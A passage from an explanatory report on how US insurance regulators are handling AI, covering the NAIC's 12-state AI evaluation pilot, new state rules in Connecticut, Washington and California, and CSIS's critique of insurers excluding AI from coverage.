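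The draft separately defines generative AI as AI that produces content "similar to, but not a direct copy of, pre-existing data or content". This definition omits "responses", the vague word in ISO's definition. A reviewer who wanted a narrower exclusion could propose the draft's wording instead. Some doubt would remain because the NAIC counts data as a kind of content, but a credit score is harder to describe as an imitation of existing data than as a response.

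### The 12-state pilot

Florida, Connecticut and Maryland are testing the supplement, along with California, Colorado, Iowa, Louisiana, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot began on March 2, 2026 and was due to run through September (Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, 2026, *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*). It includes property and casualty, life, and health insurers. Florida can take part without having adopted the bulletin because officials ask the questions under powers they already have.

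Each state concentrates on domestic insurers, those legally based in the state. An insurer based in Illinois could sell thousands of policies in Florida without either state questioning it in the pilot. Officials also spend more time on systems that could seriously harm consumers or the insurer's finances than on back-office software.

The pilot may include only a small number of insurers. In December 2025, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said ten were set to take part, according to *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton). That is fewer than one per state now involved, so the number has presumably grown. Industry trade groups were heavily criticizing the project that December.

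The results published by the end of August were about the questionnaire, not the insurers. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out on its own, according to the NAIC's minutes. Coral Manning, a Wisconsin official, reported that states had been able to tailor the questions to individual companies. She also said the group needed to clarify several definitions, including the difference between an insurer's "AI program" and its "governance program" (NAIC 2026, materials for a July meeting). Nicole Crockett of Florida called the process effective and credited the close collaboration between states, which had been meeting nearly every week. Both officials represent states running the pilot, so the survey of participating insurers, open until September 30, should be a better test of the questions.

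Officials keep each insurer's answers confidential as far as state law allows, so the public may never learn which insurers had untested models, although the NAIC could publish totals. The NAIC planned two more drafts in the fall and a vote on the final version at its national meeting in November.

On August 13, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, gave the working group some indirect evidence of how insurers are likely to answer. He said that when he asks insurers how they govern AI, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Most of this comes from conversations, and he has not seen much documentation. AM Best has no formal process for collecting the information, so this is one analyst's impression.

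An insurer that has adopted ISO's exclusion, CG 40 47, is in an awkward position. It presents human review as a safeguard for its own AI, and officials ask in Exhibit B whether it has such review, but the exclusion makes no exception for customers who review their AI's output.

Imsirovic also warned that many insurers may depend on the same AI vendors, so one weakness could affect many of them at once. Insurers give much the same reason for excluding their customers' AI from coverage. One faulty model could, in principle, leave an insurer with thousands of claims and disrupt the system it uses to process them.

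### New rules in three states

#### Connecticut

Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims, Rodriguez (2026) reported on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Insurers would also need a way to halt AI actions they had not authorized.

This seems to go further than the supplement, in which officials ask an insurer when it last tested a model and how it monitors the model afterwards. A requirement to halt unauthorized actions makes most sense for AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task without waiting for a person. An agent might pay a claim, for example, rather than only recommend payment as an ordinary chatbot could. At the August meeting, Imsirovic advised regulators to look for a "kill switch" on such systems. Connecticut's commissioner, Joshua Hershman, asked him how oversight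 should vary by type of AI and level of risk.

Suppose the contractor whose deck collapsed works in Connecticut, and his insurer uses AI to search his project records. The system finds the chatbot's estimate, and the insurer denies the claim under CG 40 47. Ongoing testing might show that the system often mistakes ordinary spreadsheets for AI output, which would help a contractor who had never used a chatbot. It would not help this contractor, whose estimate did come from one, because the proposal concerns how the insurer uses AI, not what its policies cover.

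#### Washington

Since May 1, 2026, Washington State has required anyone who submits a new rate or form filing through SERFF to state whether AI was used to prepare or support it, according to AAIS's *Washington State Issues Notification of New AI Filing Questions* (2026). If so, the filer must identify the system and briefly describe its effect on the filing.

This rule applies to AI exclusions, but only to how insurers write them. An insurer that drafted its exclusion with a chatbot would have to disclose that to Washington, but could still deny coverage to a customer who had used a chatbot to draft a contract. The disclosure might prompt a reviewer to check the insurer's explanation of the form more carefully. The rule came too late for many of the exclusions, however, because filings peaked nationally in February.

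#### California

California will require insurers to assess how AI, climate change, cyber threats and other risks could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). This could lead the regulator to consider customers' AI as well as insurers' own software, because a large number of AI claims would also affect an insurer's finances.

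Requiring insurers to report their AI risk could also encourage exclusions. The insurer in the earlier example could owe $500 million if its customers' shared AI model failed. If it has to report that risk, it can hold more capital, buy reinsurance or exclude AI from its policies. An exclusion is probably the cheapest option for the insurer, and a regulator concerned only with solvency would have little reason to object.

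### "Regulating by withdrawal"

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States. It says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", refusing to cover AI when they could set conditions for covering it.

Insurers have often made their customers safer by setting conditions. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and many American fire codes are based on its standards. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. Businesses accept an insurer's conditions to get coverage or a lower price. An insurer could similarly cover the furniture company's chatbot as long as an employee checked any statement about a competitor. With an outright exclusion, the company gets no insurance benefit from checking.

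CSIS thinks the insurers' main difficulty is that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards customers describe exist, and it does not blame the insurers. It also cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, which applied nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the gap between what customers and insurers know.

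Some insurers already offer the kind of arrangement CSIS wants. CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask about a customer's AI governance before offering coverage. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But CSIS considers these products too small to make much difference, because their limits stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

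The criticism depends on a stronger claim, that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited". This is true of some, such as a contractor who can't take a job at a public school because the district requires coverage his policy no longer provides. It is much less true of a bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus, because the owner can accept a small risk. Businesses already do many things that a CGL policy doesn't cover, such as giving advice that might cost a customer money.

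#### A federal-state group

CSIS wants the NAIC to convene a working group of federal and state officials before the current exclusions become "a second generation of forms". Insurers copy each other's wording, and once dozens of them have based their policies and prices on a definition, changing it requires new filings in every state.

The proposal is one of four from CSIS, which also recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed organizations to verify companies' AI safeguards, and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modeled on the law for nuclear accidents. CSIS says the other three proposals depend on the database, because insurers can't price a risk without data on losses. This is a problem for the working group, which would have to meet soon to influence the forms, long before a new database had much in it.

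In 2001, regulators negotiated a terrorism exclusion even though nobody could predict how often attacks would occur. A group on AI could discuss a size threshold like the one in that exclusion, or an exception for output that a person has checked. But regulators had more leverage in 2001, because insurers needed their permission quickly, before reinsurance contracts expired. Most states have already let insurers use at least one AI exclusion.

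#### The case for leaving it to insurers

A good reply to the criticism is that regulators oversee insurers' solvency and protect consumers, but generally let insurers choose which risks to cover, as CSIS itself notes. If a commissioner made the insurer in the $500 million example cover AI and the shared model then failed, the insurer might go bankrupt. A shopkeeper with an ordinary claim, such as one from a customer who slipped on a wet floor, could then have to wait for a guaranty fund to pay.

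Legislatures also usually decide whether to require insurance. Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. A legislature could require coverage for some uses of AI too.

The reply gives a commissioner a good reason not to order insurers to cover chatbots, but a weaker reason not to hold the meeting that CSIS proposes. In the terrorism negotiations, regulators got the exclusion narrowed without forcing any insurer to cover a risk that would ruin it.

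CSIS also sees a democratic problem in leaving the decision to insurers, who answer only to their owners and need not consider the public interest. Against this, it argues that legislators are often too slow. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades and passed laws for only a few sectors, while cyber insurers' questionnaires became a common checklist for companies' computer security. This argument supports letting insurers set conditions for coverage, which they can't do if they exclude AI altogether.

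### Official responses to the exclusions

Neither the summary nor the minutes of the NAIC's August meeting on AI record any discussion of the exclusions. Officials from Florida, Connecticut and Maryland attended, almost four months after The Information reported that their states had approved the most exclusions. The hour-long meeting covered the pilot and AM Best's presentation, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The NAIC had asked the group that met to work on insurers' use of AI, so another committee, such as one that deals with commercial insurance, might be better suited to discussing exclusions.

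Connecticut's department did not issue a press release about the exclusions either. Its *Press Releases* (2026) page lists 24 announcements from January 6 to November 12, on subjects including health insurance rates, flood safety and the department's new office. On April 27, four days after The Information's article, it encouraged residents to prepare for financial emergencies. The department may have discussed AI exclusions elsewhere, such as in letters to insurers. It was also changing leaders when it received many of the exclusions. Hershman was interim commissioner in January, and the state senate confirmed him on April 10.

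In one of the announcements, from July, the department invited consultants to study how Connecticut nonprofits could get better access to liability insurance. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but the consultants could easily ask whether nonprofits' policies now exclude it.
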